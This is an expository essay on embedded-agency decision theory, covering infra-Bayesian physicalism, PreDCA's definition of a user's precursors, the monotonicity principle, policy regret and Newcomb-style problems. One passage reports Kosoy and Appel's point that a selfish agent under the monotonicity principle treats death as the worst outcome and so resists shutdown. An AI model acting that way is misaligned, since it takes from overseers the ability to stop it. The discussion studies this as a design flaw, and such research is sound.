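The difficulty is in deciding what counts as behaving like π. Write G^y(h) for the action that program G returns on history h according to the computational universe y. The naive definition requires the program to agree with π on every history:

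$$C^{\pi}_{\text{naive}}=\{(y,\alpha)\in\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma:\;G^{y}(h)=\pi(h)\ \text{for every history } h\}$$

This resembles the rule in updateless decision theory. Kosoy and Appel reject it because it requires the agent to account for copies of itself that have false memories. An agent that has to do this can't rely on its own memory, so it can't learn.

In one example, a robot reads a report on whether a bridge is safe, and the next day it decides whether to cross. The bridge is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the report is correct in both cases. If the bridge is safe, the robot loses 10 by staying put. If it is unsafe, crossing would be disastrous. In the unsafe case, a prankster also starts a copy of the robot's program on the second day, with a memory of having read "safe". If the copy decides to cross, he smashes equipment worth 30.

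A sensible robot crosses if it remembers reading "safe". Under the naive definition, this policy also governs the prankster's copy, which decides to cross, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15. A robot that never crosses has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. By this definition, the robot should therefore ignore a report that is always correct.

Kosoy and Appel prefer a definition that they call fair:

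$$C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}}=\{(y,\alpha)\in\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma:\;G^{y}(h)=\pi(h)\ \text{for every } h\in H_{y,\alpha}\}$$

Here H with the subscripts y and α contains only histories in which the world ran the agent's program at every earlier step, with the action that the history records. If a history includes results from a computer that the agent uses, those results must also be correct according to y.

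The prankster's copy fails the first of these conditions, because nobody ran the program on the first day with the report "safe". The robot's policy therefore no longer determines what the copy does. The copy's choice becomes another thing the robot is uncertain about, and in the worst case the copy crosses regardless of the robot's policy.

| Policy | Loss if safe | Loss if unsafe, naive | Loss if unsafe, fair | Expected loss, naive | Expected loss, fair |
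|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross if it remembers "safe" | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Never cross | 10 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 20 |

The fair definition makes the sensible policy the better one, but it does not stop the prankster, and it protects the robot only from memories of steps that never took place. If the prankster had also run the copy through the first day and shown it a forged report, the copy's history would have been unbroken, and the robot's policy would have applied to the copy.

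Only gaps in the sequence of computations break an agent's history. As Kosoy told Filan, the history is still continuous if the agent goes to sleep and its sequence of actions and observations continues from the same point when it wakes up.

With L as the loss and ζ as the prior over hypotheses, the loss of a policy is then

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi,\zeta)=\bigl(\mathrm{Br}(\zeta\ltimes\Theta)\cap\top_{C^{\pi}_{\text{fair}}}\bigr)(L)$$

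The expression in the outer brackets stands for the contributions in the transformed prior that put all their weight on possibilities in the fair set.

Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. When they published it, their one result in its favour was that the fair set does not depend on the policy's idle entries, which are what π prescribes for histories containing an action that π would never take. The dualist value of a policy does not depend on them either. Kosoy and Appel hoped to support the definition further by proving that agents using it can learn, but had not yet done so. The quantum application doesn't help decide between the definitions, because *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* reports that all of its theorems hold for both.

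The theory agrees with dualism when there really is a boundary. Kosoy and Appel prove that if an agent cares only about its own history, and nobody simulates it on histories that didn't happen, every policy has the same loss in their theory as in the dualist model. If loss in the umbrella example is 10 minus utility, "carry only in rain" has a loss of 1.2 in both. The two theories can disagree once somebody runs the agent's program on other inputs, because the agent then counts those runs as its own experiences.

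### Finding whoever could have prevented an agent

Kosoy's proposal for an AI system that helps its user depends on these definitions, because the system has to find its user in a world described without reference to either of them. It starts by looking for its precursors. A program H is a precursor of a program G if there is some policy under which H would have prevented G from ever running. An engineer who switches on an AI system is a precursor of it, because the system's code would never have run if she had followed the policy "leave it off".

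Anyone who could have cut off the electricity also meets the definition, so it is too broad to pick out the user by itself. *PreDCA* also requires the user to be causally close to the system when it starts. A person with their hands on the keyboard is closer than somebody in the next room. The user is also defined as the person as they were before the system existed, so that the system can't make its task easier by changing what its user wants.

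The definition fails when a hypothesis is already certain that H created G. To find out what would happen if the engineer left the system off, one keeps only the contributions that put all their weight on her leaving it off. Every nonzero contribution in this hypothesis puts its weight on her switching it on, so only the contribution that assigns zero to everything remains, and it doesn't determine whether the system would run. The test therefore cannot count the engineer as a precursor, even though she created the system and could have refused to.

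This is the five-and-ten problem again, with another agent's choice in place of one's own. Kosoy notes that one can reasonably assume Knightian uncertainty about one's own future actions, but not about everything other agents have done. She considers whether such confident hypotheses might be so complicated that the prior gives them little weight, but doesn't rely on this possibility.

Kosoy's repair is to replace this "hard" counterfactual with a "soft" one, which also uses coarser versions of the hypothesis. A coarser version allows everything the original allows, and more. For example, it might specify that the system runs if and only if the engineer switches it on, but leave open whether she does. The engineer is a precursor in that version. Kosoy suggests taking all the coarser versions in the prior, applying the counterfactual to them together, and rescaling what is left.

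The repair works only if the prior favours the right coarser versions. A different coarser version might leave open both whether the engineer switches the system on and whether the switch has any effect. In that version, her refusal might not have prevented anything. Simpler descriptions get more weight, but nobody has shown that they keep the connections that matter. Kosoy herself lists possible major conceptual holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns about the proposal.

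### Why more computation can never be worse

The most serious objection to the theory is that it limits what its agents can want. In the lamp example, the probability that the box doesn't run the program is at most 0.7, but it could be zero, because the box might run the program every time and usually ignore the answer. More generally, the bridge transform can show that the world is running a program, but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further programs. Kosoy told Filan that something smaller than quantum fields might encode many suffering people, and we would not know.

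As a result, if an agent judges everything by the worst case, a preference that a certain program not run can't influence its choices, because in the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the loss function might as well obey what they call the monotonicity principle, under which the loss never goes up when the world runs more programs.

Kosoy gives the example of an agent without memory that cares only about being in a red room or a green room. The principle requires existing in neither room to be the worst outcome and existing in both to be the best, with existing in only one room in between. The agent may prefer red to green, but it can't regard existing only in the green room as worse than existing in neither.

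For an agent that cares about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel define the loss as

$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{ha\in X_{y,\alpha}}\;\max_{d\,\sqsupseteq\,ha}\;L(d)$$

where X is the set of histories that the agent actually lives through, each ending with an action, and d is a complete history that continues one of them. If a copy of the agent dies early, the formula gives it the loss of the worst life it could still have had. If its remaining options had losses of 2 and 9, dying counts as 9. The minimum then picks out the copy that does best. If two copies live full lives with losses of 3 and 8, the total loss is 3, and the second copy's bad life makes no difference.

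So for a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel point out that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. An unselfish agent has a similar problem, since its worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters. It cannot want a happy person's life to continue and also want a miserable person's life not to happen. Many people would say that some lives are worse than no life at all, but the theory cannot represent that preference.

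Kosoy and Appel offer four possible replies, roughly in order of how plausible they find them:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no reason to make us so, and it took people centuries to stop regarding their own minds as having a special place in the universe. Describing human preferences may need a theory of dualist agents in a physicalist world.
- Something is wrong with the mathematics. One could keep only the cases in which as few programs as possible run, but this would spoil the way the theory handles more detailed descriptions, and they expect it to damage the agent's ability to learn.
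- No agent has died before, so it can never be certain what death is like. An agent that seems to prefer death to a bad life may really be giving some probability to an afterlife.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

The reply about death is the hardest to believe. Someone can prefer death to years of torture without expecting anything to come afterwards, and redescribing that preference as a belief about an afterlife looks like a way to save the theory. The reply about human dualism is more plausible, but it creates a problem for Kosoy's proposal, because a system that looks for its user among physicalist agents might then misread what the user wants.

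Kosoy and Appel also argue that the principle might do little damage in practice. If an AI system adopted a person's preferences with this distortion, it would choose badly between the end of everything and an even worse future, but if those were the only options, something would already have gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no reason to. This is a reasonable argument that the distortion would rarely matter, but it is less reassuring about how much would be at stake when it did. They say that the question needs more careful analysis, and a year later Kosoy still considered the principle the strongest objection to the theory.

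### Removing the restriction

Ogren's revision changes what counts as a hypothesis. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a hypothesis is a set of contributions over pairs (y, α), with no physical states, and it has to meet two conditions. The actual outputs y must be among those in α. And for every function s from Γ to Γ,

$$\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_{*}\,\Theta\subseteq\Theta$$

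This applies the earlier rewriting procedure to the whole hypothesis, so an agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world has computed it. If physics leaves three computational universes open and the hypothesis allows the first to be the true one, the hypothesis must also allow the other two.

Neither condition requires the hypothesis to allow that more programs are running than it says. The old bridge transform introduced that possibility by always including the case where α has shrunk to a single member, which means the world is running every program. Ogren calls the old version "liberal" and defines a "conservative" one. The conservative version keeps only the contributions in which α is as large as Ξ, the original belief about outputs and physics, permits. It then adds whatever is needed to satisfy the two conditions. In Kosoy's words, it assumes that a program doesn't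 run "unless Ξ contains a reason" why it must.

To see the difference, suppose that the program connected to the lamp simulates somebody in pain, and that an agent loses 10 if the program runs. The agent can keep the box or replace it with one whose lamp has the same probabilities whatever the program outputs.

| | Largest expected loss, liberal | Largest expected loss, conservative |
|---|---|---|
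| Keep the box | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Replace it | 10 | 0 |

Under the liberal transform, the program might be running in either case, so the agent has no reason to act, whereas under the conservative transform, the agent replaces the box.

The conservative transform is close to the simple repair that Kosoy and Appel considered and set aside, since both keep the cases in which the fewest programs run. The added step ensures that the result is always a valid hypothesis in the new sense. Kosoy, who has described the same change, regards the new framework as more natural in other ways too, but thinks there is still some truth in the monotonicity principle as a claim about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding its effects, but it can't be certain that a program isn't running just because it has noticed no effects. The agent in the example may now prefer a world without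 the simulation, but its confidence that it has achieved one comes from an assumption built into its beliefs, which no observation could fully confirm.

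## What else changes when a policy is replaced

Replacing one umbrella policy with another doesn't change the weather, so the two are easy to compare. The comparison is harder when someone responds to what the agent does. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent cooperates every time and earns 30 points.

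How much the agent would have earned by defecting every time depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the opponent's ten cooperative moves fixed, the agent would have earned 10 × 5 = 50, which is 20 more than the 30 it earned by cooperating. If we hold the opponent's policy fixed and let the opponent respond, the agent would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. That makes 14, which is 16 less than it earned by cooperating.

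A dualist model gives the answer 14. Tit-for-tat is a function from histories to moves, so it is an ordinary environment μ. Replacing π in V(π, μ) leaves that function fixed, although the moves it outputs vary.

### Policy regret

Holding the opponent's moves fixed looks like a mistake, but the usual way of measuring a learning algorithm's performance does exactly that. In the standard setting, a player chooses an action Xₜ in each round t and suffers a loss fₜ. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let each loss depend on all the player's actions so far, so that an adversary can react to them. The usual measure, called regret, compares the player with the best sequence of actions y in some class C over T rounds:

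$$\text{regret}=\max_{y\in C}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y_t)\bigr]$$

The last term replaces the current action but keeps the earlier ones, so the adversary is still reacting to what the player really did. Arora and colleagues object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary responds to one sequence while the player manages to "secretly play" another. Their alternative, policy regret, replaces the earlier actions too:

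$$\text{policy regret}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-\min_{y\in C}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

The two measures agree if the player's earlier actions don't affect the losses, just as they don't affect the weather. Against tit-for-tat, the measures rank the players in opposite orders. In the table, a missed payoff counts as a loss, and each player is compared with "always cooperate" and "always defect".

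| Player | Payoff over ten rounds | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Always defects | 14 | 0 | 16 |

The defector has no regret in the usual sense, although it earned less than half as much. After the first round its opponent always defected, and against those moves nothing would have done better than defecting. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can keep its regret low in this way without learning to choose well, by provoking the adversary into punishing every action equally.

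*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an algorithm with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The cooperator is a counterexample, at least if the only alternatives are to repeat one action, because it has no policy regret but its ordinary regret grows by 2 every round. Policy regret also depends on which alternatives are allowed. If C contains every sequence of ten moves, the best one is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32, so the cooperator has a policy regret of 2.

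Policy regret is harder to keep small than ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret per round will shrink towards zero against every adversary. Their proof uses an action that the player has some positive probability p of choosing first. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. After that, it assigns a loss of 1 in every round if the player opened with that action, and no loss otherwise. The player's expected loss is about p per round, while a player that always chose some other action would lose nothing. Ordinary regret is zero because no later action changes the losses.

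They also prove a positive result for adversaries that remember only the last m actions. The player repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and learns only from the batch's average. Against tit-for-tat, which remembers one action, a single round of defection after cooperation pays 5, so defecting looks better than cooperating. But five rounds of it pay 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, an average of 1.8, compared with 3 for continuing to cooperate. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the new one's policy regret is at most

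$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

When the player chooses among a fixed number of actions, this method keeps policy regret from growing faster than T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The method works because such an adversary's responses soon stop depending on how the player behaved before.

### A twin who runs the same program

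Tit-for-tat responds only to moves that the agent has already made. Suppose instead that two robots run the same deterministic program and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Neither observes anything before it moves, so a policy is just a choice between cooperating and defecting. Neither robot's move causes the other's, yet the two moves are certain to match. If we suppose that one robot had defected, we have to decide whether to suppose that the other had defected too.

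Causal evaluation, one of three well-known rules for what else changes when a policy is replaced, changes only what the agent's policy causes. Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls the method "mini-surgery" on a causal model, because it removes the equation that normally determines a variable, sets the variable to a chosen value, and leaves every other equation alone. He writes this operation as do(X = x) and shows that it amounts to moving the probability of each excluded possibility onto possibilities that share its past.

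Evidential evaluation treats the policy as evidence, and updates the probability of everything the policy is evidence about. Pearl objects that a patient who reasoned like this would avoid the doctor to reduce the chance of being seriously ill. Suppose that one person in ten is ill, and that 80 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy people see a doctor. Then about 47 per cent of those who go are ill, compared with about 2 per cent of those who stay away. But sending someone to the doctor does not make them ill, so under do(go) the chance stays at 10 per cent.

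Functional evaluation changes the output of the agent's program everywhere, along with whatever depends on it. If D is the policy in force at the boundary B, G* is the policy that the program computes, and h runs over complete histories, the three rules are

$$U_{\text{causal}}(B,\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid do(D=\pi))\,u(h)$$

$$U_{\text{evidential}}(B,\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid D=\pi)\,u(h)$$

$$U_{\text{functional}}(B,\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid do(G^{*}=\pi))\,u(h)$$

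For the twins, let p be the probability that the other robot cooperates.

| Rule | What happens to the twin's move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | It stays as it was | 3p | 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p |
| Evidential | It matches, because one move is evidence of the other | 3 | 1 |
| Functional | It matches, because one program produces both | 3 | 1 |

The causal evaluator defects whatever p is. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, report that many decision theorists accept this result, arguing that defecting earns more whether the twin cooperates or defects. Soares and Fallenstein reply that this comparison includes an impossible situation, in which the robots make different moves.

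They also concede that the causal rule is right for a related question. If an engineer could reprogram one robot after the copying while the other kept the old program, she should make that robot defect. If she is writing the program both will run, she should make it cooperate. So the rules differ partly in where they place the boundary. The engineer who reprograms one robot draws B around that robot, and the author of the shared program draws it around the program wherever it runs.

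The causal rule's answer also depends on when the agent chooses. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that follows the rule and is about to be copied. It would rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy, because the copy would inherit the change and both would earn more. If it could rewrite itself only after being copied, it would decline, because its decision would no longer affect the copy's.

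The evidential and functional rules give the same answer in the twins case but different answers in a case of blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system that trades shares and sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the system perfectly from its code. The researcher sends the system a letter demanding $100 million and explaining the whole situation in only two cases: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system won't pay.

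Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so a system using the evidential rule pays, since it expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. Systems using the causal and functional rules refuse, because neither the payment nor the program's output affects whether there is a scandal. Before any letter arrives, the expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million for a system that would pay and 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

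The functional rule handles both cases well, but it requires specifying what depends on the program's output. *Embedded Agency* mentions treating exact copies as entirely under the agent's "logical control", and describes the broader problem as a world that contains several pieces roughly shaped like the agent. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the agent should still cooperate. But this assumes that the opponent's move depends on the agent's. If the opponent were a different program that happened to agree with the agent equally often, the agent would have no reason to cooperate.

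Soares and Fallenstein add that even an exact copy may be hard to recognise if its code is in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Kosoy and Appel address this part of the problem with their bridge transform, which looks for any effect of the program's output on the physical world. In Garrabrant's theory, whoever picks the frame decides which displays change together.

Knowing what depends on what doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the total is at most 10, each is paid the number they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human and the other is a program that can simulate him. The human has heard that the program predicts people very well, so he writes 9 and expects it to write 1. The program's simulation shows that he will write 9, so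 it writes 1. His choice depends on his beliefs about such programs in general, and no output from the program in this game will change them.

### Environments that respond to the policy

In a policy-dependent environment, the response depends on what the agent would do as well as on what it does. A dualist environment gives probabilities μ(o | h, a), which are the same for every policy that produces history h and action a, while a policy-dependent environment gives μ(o | h, a, π), which can also vary with the policy π.

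The standard example is Newcomb's problem, and Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a small version of it. An agent may take a closed box, or the closed box and an open one containing $1. A predictor has already read the agent's policy. It put $10 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the policy takes one box with probability p, and the predictor's accuracy is α, the policy's value is

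$$V(p)=10\,\bigl[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\bigr]+(1-p)$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the closed box is full. With an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box is worth 9 and always taking both is worth 2. With an accuracy of 0.5, which is chance, they are worth 5 and 6. The two policies are equally good at 0.55, so always taking one box is better at any accuracy above that, which is only slightly better than chance.

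*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based programs that learn in such environments. These programs estimate the reward from each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. They can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which is one that chooses only actions that are best for an agent that already has that policy.

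Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.9 and the program usually takes one box but occasionally tries both. The predictor reads the policy and doesn't foresee the individual experiments, so the closed box is full about 90 per cent of the time whatever the program does that day. One box therefore pays about $9 and both pay about $10. As the program starts to take both more often, the predictor leaves the closed box empty more often. Eventually the program takes both almost every time and earns about $2, even though taking both paid a dollar more than taking one at every stage. The program went wrong because it compared actions while holding the prediction fixed, just as the figure of 50 for defecting was calculated with tit-for-tat's moves held fixed.

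Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that a program may normally be unable to converge to it. This could happen if a pursuer reads the agent's policy and waits in whichever of two towns the agent is more likely to visit. If the agent is more likely to choose one town, the other is safer, so only an even split is ratifiable. A program that always favours the action with the better record will keep overshooting that split.

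*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that can run a copy of the agent. In one example, the environment uses the copy to work out what the agent would do if every past reward had been zero. The imagined history can be any history, whereas in Bell and colleagues' environments it can differ from the real one only in the latest observation. So the entries a policy never uses can affect its value, as in the game where Player 2 anticipated Player 1's last move.

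Infra-Bayesian theory has a device for turning an environment of this kind into an ordinary one. An adversary guesses the agent's whole policy at the start, and the environment then responds as it would to the guessed policy. If the agent ever does something that the guess ruled out, it receives an unlimited reward, which the theory calls Nirvana. With a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem becomes

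| Agent's policy | Adversary guesses "one box" | Adversary guesses "both boxes" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | Unlimited | 10 |
| Both boxes | Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by its worst case. A wrong guess by the adversary is never the worst case, so the adversary guesses correctly, and each policy gets the same value as it would with the predictor. The new environment does not respond to the policy itself, because the adversary's guess is another unknown fact about the world.

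The device works only if wrong guesses can be exposed. Suppose an employer pays $10 to any agent that would return a lost wallet, and no wallet ever turns up. The adversary can guess that an honest agent would keep the wallet, so the agent gets nothing and never has a chance to prove the guess wrong. Honest and dishonest policies then have the same worst case. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a wallet turns up, the unlimited reward deters the wrong guess. Some versions of the device use a large finite reward, in which case the chance of finding a wallet has to be high enough for the reward to deter the wrong guess.

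Aryal and colleagues built a simple infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem. It chose the better policy on both sides of the 0.55 threshold. However, they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It chose by comparing the values of a range of policies, and any agent that could calculate V(p) would have done as well. The test supports the idea of evaluating whole policies, but provides little evidence about worst-case reasoning.

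### Supposing that a program had another policy

A deeper problem with the functional rule is that a deterministic program G has exactly one policy, G*, and logic determines which one. Supposing that G* is some other policy is like supposing that 7 × 9 is 42. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who knows what G does can prove any claim about what would happen if it did something else.

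In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* raises against dualism, an agent takes $5 instead of $10 because it has proved that it would get nothing by taking the $10. The proof misleads the agent, since its conclusion is true only because the agent does not take the $10.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a search that avoids this result by going through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, the agent looks for a proof that some policy leads to it, and it adopts the first such policy it finds. If the agent could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false assumption. It might then adopt the policy it had ruled out. A consistent system of logic cannot lead to such a result, so the agent never finds a proof that it won't adopt a policy. The chicken rule achieves something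 similar more directly, by having the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take.

These remedies work for an agent evaluating its own options, but not for someone evaluating another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "low", in a world where "high", "medium" and "low" would yield payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove that this program never outputs "medium". It follows that if it did output "medium", the payoff would be 3, so the search may return "medium" as the program's best policy. Evaluating U(B, π) for a thermostat raises the same problem, because a thermostat is simple enough for us to prove what it does.

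Jessica Taylor, who works on the foundations of agency, suggests two ways to avoid these contradictory suppositions. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A and then does X. Later it runs A and finds that A always outputs X in that situation, but it still wants to say that it could have done Y.

Taylor first suggests that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. While the robot was deciding, it didn't know what it would do, so it could compare what would follow from X and from Y and choose between them. Once it knows its action, the question about Y no longer has a useful answer. Taylor sees a problem with this view: what is still open for one agent may already be settled for another that has had longer to think, so it becomes hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. The view also doesn't block the five-and-ten argument, since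 an agent may become certain of its action before it acts.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, agrees that ordinary logical "if" statements are a poor tool here. He thinks someone who denies that there are facts about counterfactuals should instead use conditional beliefs, meaning how likely the agent thinks each result is, given an action. Normally one calculates these by dividing by the probability of the action, which is impossible if that probability is zero. Demski would treat conditional beliefs as basic, so that an agent could have them even about an action it is sure it won't take. He believes this would solve the five-and-ten problem.

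Taylor prefers her second suggestion, that source code depends on policy. If the robot had done Y, its code would have been something other than A, perhaps B, and it would have found B when it looked. There is no contradiction, because B does output Y. The five-and-ten argument fails too. The agent may prove that code A takes the $5, but when it considers taking the $10 it supposes that its code is not A, so the proof does not apply to that case.

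This means that what the robot sees early on can depend on what it would do later, and that the past would have been different, since somebody must have written B. Demski objects that this only moves the difficulty further back, because B may conflict with what we know about the programmers. Taylor accepts that the change has consequences backwards in time, and expects the chain of consequences to end in something that could consistently have been different, such as a random event or the initial conditions of the universe.

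Demski's more serious objection is that worlds with different code may also differ from ours in other ways. Suppose an agent has gone left many times and earned $10 each time, while going right would pay $5. To consider going right, it has to imagine code that goes right despite all that experience. Such code might be most likely in a world where going right pays $100. If so, the agent would go right in our world, where it pays only $5. Demski argues that the agent might never learn to go left consistently. Once it had gone right rarely enough, there would always be some imaginary program that makes an exception in that situation, in a world where going right pays unusually well. He admits that the argument is loose.

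Taylor replies that keeping the code fixed is stranger. If we suppose that the same code goes right, we have to imagine that a program designed to find the best option finds the worse one. It is easier to imagine that the program was designed for something else. She concedes that her proposal is unfinished and doesn't determine which program B is. One simple choice is a copy of A with a single exception added, though somebody who reads the code might punish the exception itself.

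Her suggestion fits the definition of U(B, π) in *PreDCA*, where we imagine the same boundary containing a program that implements π. But it doesn't settle what the twin does, because it doesn't specify how far back the difference in code begins. If we change the code in one robot, we get the causal rule's answer. If we suppose that the programmers wrote different code and installed it in both, we get the functional rule's answer.

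### The policy as a cause

Pearl's surgery also avoids contradictions, by removing whatever fixed a variable's old value before setting a new one. Barnett applies this method to policies in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. He agrees with causal decision theory that only causal dependence matters, but thinks it wrongly ignores predictors and simulations of the agent. His policy-based causal decision theory therefore includes a node for the agent's policy in the causal graph.

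In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the policy to the action and another from the policy to the prediction. The prediction then determines what is in the closed box. Ordinary causal decision theory sets the action node, and the prediction stays as it was. Setting the policy node changes both:

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid do(\text{POLICY}=\pi))\,U(o)$$

With a perfect predictor, the policy "take one box" is worth 10 and "take both" is worth 1. The calculation doesn't assume any influence on the past, because the policy existed before the prediction. This method also keeps the advantages of causal evaluation. In the doctor example, no arrow runs from the policy to the illness, so the agent has no reason to stay at home.

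What else changes when a policy is replaced depends on which arrows leave the policy node. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett quotes, a psychologist offers someone $1,000. Last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if he predicted that she would refuse the offer, and nothing if he predicted that she would accept. He may have based the prediction on a gene that determines the choice or on a study of her childhood. If he examined the policy itself, an arrow runs from the policy to the prediction, so replacing the policy can change the prediction. If he looked at the gene, the gene is a common cause of the policy and the prediction. Setting the policy node then cuts the link from the gene to the policy without changing the prediction, so accepting the offer is better by $1,000, even though the psychologist is equally accurate in both cases.

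The twin robots raise the same issue. If the policy node stands for what the programmers decided, it affects both robots' moves, and cooperating is better. If it stands for the state of one robot's memory after the copying, it doesn't affect the other robot's move, and defecting is better. Barnett thinks we need to settle what a policy is and where it is located in time. The theory gives the right results if one can find a node that is early enough to influence every predictor and copy and still belongs to the agent, but a decision the programmers made before the robot existed may not belong to the robot.

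### What the modeller has to supply

None of these rules can start from the agent's code and the laws of physics alone. Each works only after someone has made certain decisions about the world:

| Rule | What one has to specify first |
|---|---|
| Causal | A causal graph in which the agent's policy or action is a single node |
| Evidential | Beliefs that cover every policy, including those the agent is certain not to follow |
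| Functional | Every copy, imitation and prediction that depends on the program's output |
| Policy-dependent environment | How the environment would respond to each possible policy |
| Source code that varies with the policy | Which program would have been there instead, and how the past would have been different |
| Policy node | When the policy came to exist, and which predictions it influences |

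Soares and Fallenstein point out that a detailed model of the world contains transistors and no node labelled "action". This is a problem for the causal rule, even though that rule may seem to need the least. A graph that replaces the transistors with one node may also leave out things that matter, such as whether one line of thought would overheat the computer.

Their proof search comes closest to avoiding such decisions. Its only inputs are the code of the environment and the code of the agent, because a proof about the outcome has to identify every copy of the agent. But it requires an oracle that can tell which sentences have proofs. It also cannot prove what the outcome will be when that depends on chance, so it could not even choose an umbrella policy.

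## Replacing one action or the whole policy

Someone can choose an umbrella policy in two ways. She can compare all four policies before looking outside and adopt the best one, or she can look first and then compare the two actions. Either way, she carries the umbrella only in the rain. In other problems, the two methods can disagree, and then it matters whether we replace one action or the whole policy.

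### When the two methods agree

The value of an umbrella policy is a sum with one term for each observation, so

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_o P(o)\,u(o,\pi(o))=\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a u(o,a)$$

The left side maximizes over whole policies chosen in advance, and the right side maximizes over actions separately for each observation. They are equal because each entry of the policy appears in only one term, so changing one entry can't make another term worse. On a rainy day she no longer multiplies by 0.3, but this doesn't affect which action is better. In a longer interaction the same reasoning applies from the last step backwards, which is how AIXI chooses its actions.

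The agreement depends on three assumptions:

- The environment responds only to what the agent does, and not to what it would do in other histories.
- The agent can tell its situations apart, so it uses each entry of its policy at most once.
- The agent's later beliefs and preferences are the ones it planned with, apart from updating on what it observes.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, note that the last assumption fails for an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose drinking a bottle of wine gives utility 1 on Monday, 2 on Tuesday, and so on, and an agent cares only about today and tomorrow. On Monday it plans to drink the wine on Tuesday. On Tuesday it prefers to wait until Wednesday, and so it never opens the bottle. An agent that cares about everything up to Friday plans to drink the wine on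 Friday and does so.

Agents with stable preferences can still change their plans if the environment responds to what they would have done, or if they lose track of where they are.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov introduced a problem called counterfactual mugging in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows these rules.

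| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy by $4,950. Once the agent has seen tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. The two methods disagree because the result on heads depends on the policy's entry for tails. Paying is still the better policy in advance if the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

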